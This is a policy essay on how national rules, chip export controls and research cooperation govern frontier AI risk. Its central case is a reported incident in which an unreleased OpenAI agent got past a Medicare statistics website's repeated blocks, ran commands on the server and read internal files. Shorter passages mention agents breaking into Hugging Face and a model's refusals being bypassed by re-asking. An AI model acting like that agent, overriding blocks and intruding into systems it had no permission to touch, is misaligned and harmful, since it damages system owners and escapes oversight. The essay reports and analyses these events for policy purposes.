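Only the EU and China clearly have the power to take a frontier model off the market for safety reasons. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Chinese regulators can suspend a service. Either order covers only the home market and can't recall an open-weight model. The American president has broad emergency powers that might be used against a dangerous model, though nobody has tested in court how far they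 reach. Japan's AI Promotion Act (2025) lets the government investigate harmful cases and advise companies, but sets no penalties for ignoring the advice.

In the United States, voluntary promises cover some of what federal law does not. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. An auditor who is free to publish could embarrass a careless company. But a company that dismisses its auditor breaks no law, and the accord gives foreign governments no right to the auditor's findings.

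### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows how these rules work when the developer is in one country and the harm is in another. On 18 June 2026, or early on 19 June in Australia, OpenAI was running an internal test in which an unreleased AI agent had to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister tabled in the Australian parliament on 23 November, to reconstruct what happened next.

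The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then turned to a website with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Rhein-Zeitung's *Nach OpenAI-Vorfall* ("After the OpenAI incident") reports that the website blocked the agent several times before it found a way in. It got the server to carry out instructions sent through the public interface, read parts of internal files and settings, and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records.

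The breach caused a small amount of harm in Australia, while the agent's developer, OpenAI, was in San Francisco, under US federal and California authority. No federal law required OpenAI to report the breach. California's law applies to OpenAI, but the breach doesn't seem to fit any of its reportable categories, since nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and no published account claims that the agent deceived OpenAI. Even if it did fit one, OpenAI would have reported it to California's emergency office, not to the Australian government.

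Australia had no AI law that required a warning either. At parliamentary hearings in October, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that reporting such incidents was at their own discretion, according to Okaz's *أستراليا تفرض رقابة مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بعد اختراق حكومي* ("Australia imposes strict oversight on AI companies after a government breach"). Both said they would welcome a legal duty to report them. Their support is believable because a clear rule would also save them from guessing what a foreign government expects, but it doesn't show how strict a rule they would accept.

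The tabled documents show that the prime minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened, which accounts for part of the delay.

| Period, in Australian dates | Length | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | OpenAI had not yet documented the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI knew but had not told Australia |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | The warning was making its way through the Australian government |

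The first period may be slightly overstated, because OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August and may have found it earlier. OpenAI found the breach in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which it began after its agents had broken into the technology company Hugging Face. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

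OpenAI finally sent its warning to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, opened it about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. They rated the incident "low" in impact, told the country's signals intelligence agency and took the website offline that evening. The AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September, after a ministerial adviser texted to ask whether anyone had involved it. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* describes an existing crisis framework for major AI incidents, but Services Australia initially handled this one as a routine website fault.

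A reporting deadline would therefore have removed only part of the delay. If OpenAI had owed Australia a report within 15 days of discovery, as in California, the warning would have come by 27 August, 69 days after the breach. New York's 72-hour deadline would have brought it forward to 15 August, still 57 days after the breach. Most of the remaining delay occurred because OpenAI wasn't monitoring its own agents closely enough. By October it was monitoring models in training in real time, and it told the state of New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

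Speed also mattered because the weakness in the website remained open for 34 days after OpenAI had recorded it, and anyone else could have used it during that time. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between the detection of a software weakness and its exploitation had shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. If that is even roughly right, a 15-day deadline is far too long for a warning about a weakness that is still open, though it may be reasonable for a full account of what went wrong.

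Australia probably could not have found the breach on its own. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a hearing on 6 October that it might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and all of them depended on OpenAI to look for the incidents and decide what to tell them.

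The head of information security at Services Australia also sought secrecy. While officials were still investigating, he wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. He may have had good reasons, such as protecting a website with a known weakness. But such an agreement could keep other governments from learning what the agent had done, so a duty to tell the victim would not by itself inform everyone else who is exposed.

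### What Australia could do afterwards

Australia could repair its own systems and complain to OpenAI. Its officials took down the website, checked its logs against OpenAI's account and arranged a call with the company's security team in San Francisco. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese protested to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Altman declined to attend a parliamentary committee's public hearings and sent Kwon, who apologised.

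Punishing OpenAI was harder. Australian law prohibits computer intrusion, and the government set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether OpenAI had broken that law. HeadTopics reports that no current law was broken, while Arab 48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026) ("A breach by an AI agent pushes Australia to tighten safety rules"), citing the Associated Press, says this is unclear. The federal police did not open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. A prosecution would also have been difficult because hacking laws mainly cover people who mean to break in, and OpenAI says that no one at the company intended the breach.

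On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the incident. It published them without the review's findings, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes, so outsiders can't check how well the recommendations fit the findings. One recommendation is to consider mandatory reporting, by a fixed deadline, of hacking by agents and of misaligned behaviour, meaning actions the developer did not intend. Another is to look at ways to encourage prompt reports of near misses, such as protecting companies that disclose them.

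The government also plans to create a regulator that can impose penalties and to place six duties on frontier developers. They would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, report incidents quickly, allow independent evaluation, publish their safety frameworks and keep up with new standards. The government expects to put a bill to parliament in 2027, so none of these duties is in force. When reporters asked whether the June incident would have broken the new laws, Albanese did not answer directly.

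California had a duty to report incidents in force five months before the breach, so Albanese was generous in calling Australia a first mover on incident reporting in general. Australia's approach is more original in that a country with no leading frontier developer would require foreign companies to report harm on its territory to it, including harm too minor for the Californian law. OpenAI has a reason to comply because it wants to do business in Australia.

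The parliamentary committee's final report is more detailed. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) counts 46 recommendations, including clear reporting deadlines and evaluators with "employee-like access" to a developer's systems. Since most frontier training happens abroad, the committee suggests that foreign developers could meet the same requirements through the network of AI safety institutes. The committee thereby concedes that Australia can't inspect a laboratory in San Francisco by itself. Its suggestion also depends on the American institute having access to share, and that institute has no legal right to such access.

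The committee also recommends barring regulators from penalising a company on the basis of information it was required to report, although they could still investigate independently. Companies with less to fear will probably report sooner and more fully. But a careless company could avoid punishment by confessing, particularly if nobody else would have discovered the breach. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, doubts that ordinary fines would deter such wealthy companies and wants their leaders to be criminally liable. The rapid review leaves this possibility open, as it asks officials to explore an offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. Threatening executives with prison might make them more careful, but it could also make them slower to admit what their agents had done.

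The Medicare case is weak evidence about catastrophic harm, because the agent took little of value and did not try to stay in the system. It is better evidence about how governments receive warnings. If an AI system were copying itself between countries, or a model had learned to attack power grids, governments would depend on the same company reports and inboxes, with much less time to act.

### Gaps and double cover

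Several gaps remain open in all five jurisdictions:

- A developer has no clear duty to warn a foreign government or organisation that its model has broken into their systems. The EU's reporting rules help only among its own members.
- No government has to approve a dangerous model before a company starts using it internally. California gets summaries, but the company writes them.
- Most near misses go unreported. A model can show a dangerous ability while doing little damage, and the reporting duties mostly begin with serious harm. California's rule on deception is a partial exception.
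- Armed forces and intelligence agencies can build and use AI models without any outside check under these rules. The EU's act exempts military and national security uses altogether.

Other cases look like gaps because no AI law mentions them, or because two countries are involved, but at least two sets of rules already apply:

- A criminal who uses AI to hack a foreign hospital usually breaks the law in both countries. Catching the criminal is the hard part.
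- Making a biological weapon with AI's help is a crime under national laws that carry out the Biological Weapons Convention, and often under terrorism laws as well.
- A large American developer that releases a model in Europe has to have a plan for catastrophic risk under both Californian and EU rules, and much of the same plan can serve for both.
- If a frontier model disables a European power grid, the grid's operator has to report it under cybersecurity law and the model's developer under the AI Act.

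## Could the rules of a few states protect everyone?

Most governments have no frontier developer to supervise, so the gaps in their laws may not matter much. Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models, and a few companies own most of the hardware. In notes republished by PodRocket, AI researcher Nathan Lambert cites estimates that Google has about 25% of AI computing power, Meta and OpenAI 11% each, and Anthropic 6%. Together, these four American companies would hold more than half. Chip production is also highly concentrated. Factories in East Asia make most advanced chips, and a single Dutch company builds the machines that print their finest patterns, as the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan points out.

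A strict American law would therefore cover most of the systems that could plausibly cause a catastrophe today, and a strict Chinese law would cover most of the rest. A careless state can't be the weakest link if it has no dangerous system to lose control of. Two governments can also change their rules faster than 190 can amend a treaty.

### Rules that spread through trade

A government with few AI developers of its own can still influence foreign ones that want to sell to its citizens. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the Brussels effect, because companies often follow EU standards worldwide. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied the idea to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). EU rules may spread because a company finds it cheaper to sell one compliant product everywhere than to make several versions, or because a foreign government copies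 the law. Siegmann and Anderljung expected both to happen for parts of the EU's AI Act, and thought large American companies were particularly likely to sell a single compliant version of systems that the act calls high-risk.

The evidence since then is mixed. A company usually sells the same model everywhere, so if a developer that signed the EU's code of practice finds and fixes a dangerous fault to comply with it, people in Kenya and Peru benefit too. But nobody can yet judge the prediction about high-risk systems, because the EU has postponed those rules.

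California and New York have adopted duties similar to the EU's, and Australia plans to do the same. But many developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily, so the companies' own practices may have influenced these laws as much as the EU did. The US government is also promoting the opposite approach. In June 2026 nearly three dozen countries signed a US-led declaration that favours pro-growth AI policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

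The Brussels effect does little about models that nobody sells in Europe, such as the unreleased agent that broke into Australia's Medicare website. The EU also has little leverage over a Chinese developer that gives its model away and earns almost nothing in Europe. Such a developer's models may also fall below the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that training took 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, both leading Chinese open-weight models when they came out in the winter of 2025–26. The European Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but it would have to enforce the rules against a company with little European revenue to lose.

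### The American case for a lead

The US government rejects global AI rules and relies on American labs keeping their technological lead. President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders on 19 November 2026 that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said this lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

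The government doesn't oppose every rule or agreement. Trump told Fox News the same week that he and China's president, Xi Jinping, both wanted moderate safety regulation and would work together on it. The desire for a lead also predates Trump's administration. In a 2022 speech quoted in Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production*, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips.

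A lead in AI has two benefits. Defenders with the best models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally good ones. A leader can also slow down for safety without losing first place. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a bigger lead allows more precautions. A global rule that careful developers obeyed and careless ones evaded would reduce both benefits.

The second reason assumes that someone can decide to use the lead for safety, but a national lead doesn't belong to any one company. Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. The table shows the best scores in Epoch's May 2026 data.

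| Developer | Country | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | 159.4 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 156.6 |
| Anthropic | United States | 156.2 |
| Meta | United States | 155.1 |
| Moonshot | China | 151.6 |

OpenAI was almost eight points ahead of China's Moonshot but less than three ahead of Google. If OpenAI had slowed down on its own, Google would probably have passed it long before Moonshot did. The US government could use the national lead for safety by slowing all four American companies at once, but no federal law requires them to slow down.

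A lead in closed models also does little good if adversaries can use those models. According to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails*, Anthropic accused the Chinese government in November 2025 of using its Claude models to automate parts of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. Anthropic can monitor the servers Claude runs on, so it at least had a chance to notice the attackers and cut them off.

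### How control of the chip supply works

The United States tries to keep its lead mainly by denying chips to its rivals. Since October 2022, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips, or the equipment for making them, to China. The controls also cover some goods made abroad with American technology, so the US government can restrict chips that never enter the United States.

But these controls applied to shipments, so Chinese companies could still rent time on the same chips in Southeast Asia. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that such remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. One Singapore-based company, Megaspeed, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years. The company denies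 diverting any to China, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

The US Commerce Department issued a rule against remote access in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explain how it works:

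1. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the centre gives more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China or certain other countries.
2. The supplier has to obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns them. If the centre won't provide enough, the authorities can presume that the supplier knew about the Chinese customers.
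3. A data centre that already has the chips needs permission before it starts to offer such access.
4. Most shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil need a licence whoever the customers are, although American companies can qualify for an exception. Shipments to the United Arab Emirates need one too, unless only pre-approved companies are involved.

The threshold in the first step equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running at 40% of their maximum speed, which is fairly typical, 750 H100s could perform the estimated training operations of Kimi K2.5 in about seven and a half months. Developers also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, so the limit would be much too low for a company aiming for the frontier. A small developer could still train a fairly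 capable model within it.

Remote access provides a quarter of China's AI computing power. If the rule cut off all of that access, and China's computing power would otherwise double every year, the loss would set China back by about five months. The real delay will probably be shorter, because Chinese companies tried to reserve capacity before the rule came out and can replace some of what they lose.

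The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside export law. The department had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that authority. A data centre could use this history to challenge the rule in court.

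China can also respond. When the United States extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies in September 2025, China imposed sweeping controls on rare earths within weeks, and both sides then shelved their measures. Al Bayan cites an International Energy Agency estimate that in 2024 China refined 91% of the rare earths used in magnets. Beijing is also willing to do without some American chips. The Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China its second-tier H200 chips, but in May 2026 Trump said that China had not approved the purchases because it wanted to develop its own, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi*. Bessent thinks Chinese chips are probably many years behind. If he is right, the controls could work for some time, but the longer they last, the more reason China has to catch up.

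### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

No country controls the whole chip supply chain, so the United States needs partners. Pax Silica, the American-led initiative to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI, began with seven countries in December 2025. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists 25 signatories by August 2026. The European Commission signed for the EU in June.

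On 15 November 2026, ten of the participants signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. They agreed that protecting sensitive technologies from theft, illicit transfer and misuse was "a shared endeavor", as was protecting the ports, power supplies and networks on which AI depends. They also resolved to set up working groups and proposed five, on subjects including supply chains, security and "pro-innovation" policy.

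The declaration contains no binding duties and doesn't mention testing or loss of control. It could help keep chips and stolen model parameters away from a reckless developer in a hostile state, but it does not restrict one in San Francisco. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips, did not sign. The Netherlands didn't either, although the EU signed the earlier declaration, which gives the Dutch some connection to the group.

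The signatories don't fully trust one another either. A day after the ceremony, the United States announced the new licence requirements for Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The same rule makes production harder for Israeli chip designers that Washington hasn't already approved. This is a sensible precaution if chips leak through friendly countries, but it means that signing a declaration doesn't guarantee easier access to chips. VOA (2026) paraphrased China as saying it opposed "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI.

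### How far behind the open-weight models are

Open-weight models are roughly half a year behind the leading American companies, so chip controls protect people for less time than they would if the rest of the world were years behind. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in mid-2026 on two leading Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking problems. It also had the models carry out simulated attacks on whole networks, including a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

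GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short problems as the best closed models from four months earlier. It got as far in the 32-step attack as a closed model almost seven months older. The table compares AISI's results with those in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Who measured, and when | Abilities | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
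| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, for models of January to September 2025 | Cyberattack | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattack | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyberattack | 6 to 7 months |

The figures don't clearly show whether the gap is closing. AISI's estimate of the lag shrank between 2025 and 2026, but Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag grew slightly. AISI also thinks it probably underestimated the open-weight models a little, because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance. But its simulated networks had no active defenders, so a model that succeeds in them might fail against a well-protected company.

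These models also have few safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again. A long attack run cost about $1.19 at DeepSeek's listed price, compared with $85 for the older closed models.

China's developers achieve this with far less hardware than their American rivals. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyberattacks when it was released, but was significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

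It is hard to tell how much of China's success depends on chips obtained in spite of export controls. According to Singh, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group built their latest models on Blackwell chips that China is not allowed to import. If he is right, stricter enforcement could widen the gap. Otherwise, Chinese developers are getting good results from worse chips, and restricting their supply further may achieve less than the US government hopes.

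### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation is another way to catch up, and it doesn't require access to the stronger model's parameters. A developer sends a strong model a huge number of questions, records the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. The copy can gain much of the stronger model's skill at a fraction of the cost, but it may not acquire the original's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

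In April 2026 the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models and announced measures against it. Many of the complaints came from American companies that compete with the companies they accuse, which gives them a motive to exaggerate. Quick imitation also doesn't prove distillation. Z.ai released GLM-5 within a week of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and some users called it a cheap alternative, but Fast Company Middle East found no suggestion that it had borrowed from Opus. GLM-5 scored 146.6 on Epoch AI's index and Opus 4.6 scored 155.3, a wider gap than the comparison implied.

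Distillation weakens the case for national control because a company exports some of its model's abilities whenever it sells access abroad. But a competitor can copy only models it can use, so distillation alone is more likely to help it keep up than pull ahead. American developers could stop most distillation by keeping their best models in-house, but they would lose sales, and outside testers and defenders would lose access. A separate safeguard, the Biden administration's export control on the parameters of advanced closed models, was never enforced, and the November rule repealed it.

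### How much time does a lead buy?

Even if control only delays the spread of dangerous abilities, the delay can be valuable. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, argued this in a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She used the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when an ability first appears in a frontier model and when it becomes widely available. In her view, governments can't stop the spread for long and should use this time to prepare. AISI similarly describes the gap between open and closed models as "preparation time".

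For a defender, this buffer lasts until open-weight models reach the present level of the best closed model. Epoch AI's four-month figure instead measures how long ago a closed model first reached the present level of the best open-weight model. In May 2026 the best closed model scored 7.8 points higher than the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index. The best open-weight score had risen by 5.1 points between December 2025 and April 2026, and at that pace open-weight models would take about seven months to reach the closed model's level. At the slower average pace since July 2025, they would take about a year. These estimates are rough, because the margins of error on the models' scores are wide enough to overlap.

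A buffer of four months to a year is therefore a reasonable guess, with six or seven months most likely for cyberattacks. In April 2026, the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyberattack ability that AISI had seen. If the lag is four to seven months, anyone would be able to get an open-weight equivalent between August and November. But AISI warned that its results could not be used to predict whether open-weight developers would match such a large jump.

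Six months is long enough to fix a known weakness in a hospital's software, but not to replace a power grid's old control systems or, in most countries, to pass a law. Slow warnings also use up some of that time. The Australian prime minister's office learned of the Medicare breach only after 92 days, about half of a six-month buffer.

Published security fixes can also help attackers until users receive them. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used published fixes for the Firefox browser to produce working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Software companies therefore have to deliver fixes almost as soon as they publish them, even if nobody outside a few American companies has a better model than GLM-5.3.

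Defenders can use open-weight models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But the same article reports an objection that a hospital can't change its methods in a week, as a criminal gang can.

The buffer also protects other countries only if their defenders can use the leading models. If the US government let only American companies use a new model to search for weaknesses, a Brazilian bank might not benefit from the American lead before criminals had an open-weight equivalent.

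### Which risks a few states can control for now

National rules are best suited to preventing accidents with the most capable AI systems. Very few companies can train these systems, and nearly all of them are in the United States. A dangerous ability that needs frontier-scale computing power will probably appear there first, so a US law could require testing and containment before it appeared anywhere else. The law would also cover models that companies use only internally, which an importing country can't inspect. But Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months*. If only the United States had such a law, Chinese developers could still cause the same kind of accident several months later.

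The developer's home country can also largely control misuse of closed models, since it can make the company monitor its customers and cut off attackers. The United States has so far chosen not to require most of this, a failure to use national power that it could correct without a treaty.

National control is much weaker against open-weight models. The United States can slow their development by restricting chips, but it can't recall one that a Chinese developer has published. Chinese companies make the open-weight models that are most capable of cyberattacks, so it would be a large improvement if China stopped them from publishing the most dangerous ones. Other countries would still depend on China's decision.

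Biological misuse is harder to judge. AISI cautions that its results cover only hacking, so the buffer for biology could be longer or shorter. A government can also control laboratories and materials at home, whichever model an attacker uses. But a few months would be little time for the world to prepare for a new disease.

A lead is least useful against a war or crisis between states, since a rival's fear of falling hopelessly behind could provoke one. American testing rules would not remove that fear in China, because China couldn't see whether the American armed forces were following them.

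## What safety knowledge can rivals share without passing on capability?

A few powerful states can offer protection only while they keep their lead. Once a rival has an equally dangerous system, everyone's safety depends on how carefully the rival handles it. Each side then has a reason to help the other avoid accidents, but that help could also make the rival's AI stronger.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that American and Chinese scientists already collaborate on AI more than scientists from any other two countries. China has been the United States' most frequent foreign partner in AI safety research since 2017, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Universities and companies check foreign partners against sanctions and export-control lists, but few of these checks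 cover what a particular kind of AI research could reveal. Bucknall and colleagues try to fill that gap by describing four risks and assessing four areas of research against them.

### Four ways that sharing can backfire

Joint safety research could speed up AI everywhere, including dangerous AI, because a method that makes systems safer may also make them more capable. A single cross-border project can have wide effects. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a neural network design that greatly advanced the field. That was ordinary AI research, but a safety project could also unexpectedly advance capabilities.

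Cooperation could also help a rival more than it helps the leading state. The leader may have little to learn from its partner, while the partner gains results, contacts with skilled people and perhaps time on better computers. A state that wants to keep its lead could object to this even if the project made both countries' systems safer.

Safety work can also expose secrets that aren't about AI. To estimate how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to a power grid, researchers have to know where the grid is weak. Diplomats worry about spying too. Axios reports that Melanie Hart, a former State Department official, told reporters China had used AI safety talks under President Biden primarily "to gather information about the United States". She also complained that the Chinese delegates often lacked technical expertise, which must have limited what they could learn about AI itself. She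 still favours talks if China sends technical experts.

Finally, a partner could use the project to do harm. It might hide a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides wrote, or borrow computers for safety experiments and run something else on them.

### Four areas of research compared

The table shows how Bucknall and colleagues rate these risks for verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. Verification means checking that another party is keeping an agreement. Protocols are written procedures and good practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure covers shared computers and software for safety research, and evaluations are tests of what a model can do or tends to do.

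| Area | Speeds up AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Opens a door to sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Low | Low | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Protocols | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Infrastructure | Low to moderate | Low to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Low to moderate | Low to moderate | Moderate | Low to moderate |

Verification methods are relatively safe to share because checking a claim about a system doesn't improve the system. A method that confirms how much computing power a training run used won't make the next run better, and the parties can agree in advance to check only facts they all know already. But mathematical proofs that a system meets its specification could reveal properties its developers didn't know about. Inspectors in a data centre might see how its owner protects it, and a partner could plant a backdoor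 in the verification code to fake compliance later. Publishing the code and paying outsiders to find faults would make that harder.

Protocols get the lowest rating throughout because they mostly record what everyone in the field already knows. They can still give one side an advantage. Bucknall and colleagues say that Chinese organisations have pushed through international telecommunications standards that favour them, then enforced them on foreign companies in China, though they consider such abuse the exception.

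Infrastructure is harder to share because it has so many uses. A cluster of chips that can run large safety experiments can also train a harmful model, although partners who share the cluster have a better chance of noticing if that happens. Software is less sensitive. Britain's AISI built Inspect and a Singaporean foundation built Project Moonshot, both programs for testing AI models, and neither reveals much about national systems.

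The gaps between the areas are small. No area is rated above moderate risk, and evaluations are only half a step riskier than verification on three counts and equal to it on the fourth. The ratings are reasoned judgements, since nobody measured how much a rival gained from any project. Bucknall and colleagues don't claim to have identified the best areas for cooperation, and they think states should not avoid the two harder ones.

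They also leave out the benefits of cooperating in each area, which is a serious omission for anyone choosing between them. Protocols are safe to share because both sides already have the knowledge, but for the same reason sharing them may not prevent many accidents. A warning that a certain trick defeats the safeguards of most models would probably do more good than a common reporting form, but it would also be more sensitive. The risk of sharing depends on a project's subject as well as its area. A test for biased answers reveals few secrets, while a verification device inside a chip could reveal a lot about the chip.

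### When safety work makes a model more useful

Safety research can also make AI systems more capable, a side effect called a capability externality. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People mark which of a model's answers they prefer, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. RLHF was meant to make AI do what its users intend, but it also made chatbots much better products.

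*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to GPT-3. The new models gave more appropriate answers and followed explicit instructions more reliably. People also preferred the answers of a new model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, at 175 billion, people preferred the new one 85% of the time. So a rival that received RLHF as a way to make its models obey would also have learned how to get better answers from a model less than a hundredth the size.

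Some of that gain came from bringing out abilities GPT-3 already had. When the researchers put worked examples in GPT-3's prompt, people preferred the new model 71% of the time, down from 85%. Defenders of RLHF have also argued that it did little to speed up AI development in its early years. In their view, safety researchers who avoided everything useful would lack the engineering experience to implement later safety methods.

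*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) offers a checklist for spotting such side effects, with questions about whether the work would improve general abilities such as reasoning, planning or efficiency, and whether it makes AI safer only by making it more capable. A "yes" counts against a project but doesn't rule it out. A government could ask the same questions about any method it was considering sharing. It could also apply the method to one of its own models and measure safety and general ability before and after.

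### Safety scores that rise with capability

Such measurement is necessary because the label "safety" is a poor guide. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether more capable models also did better on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. To measure capability, it combined the results of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning into one score for each model. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models.

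The table shows some of the results. A higher safety score always means a safer model. A correlation of 100% means the capability score and the benchmark rank the models in the same order, and −100% means they rank them in opposite orders.

| What the benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
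| Giving answers that people like (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Treating people equally whatever their age, gender or race | 33.2% |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks (prompts that get round safeguards) | −31.4% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model and present its higher benchmark scores as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing.

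More capable models got better marks for ethics, but this doesn't show that safety methods pass on capability, because a technique could raise a model's ethics mark without changing its reasoning. The figures are more useful for deciding what help to give. If a property improves as models become more capable, a rival will get much of it anyway. Flattery, jailbreaks and dangerous knowledge did not go away in more capable models, so help with those problems would add more. Such help is also less likely to be capability research labelled as safety work, although each method would still need testing.

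All of those models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer results are more mixed. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 48 of which were good enough for the main comparison. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to other benchmarks on the same subject. More capable models tended to do worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. Refusing harmful requests was largely separate from capability, but the models that were best at it also tended to refuse harmless ones.

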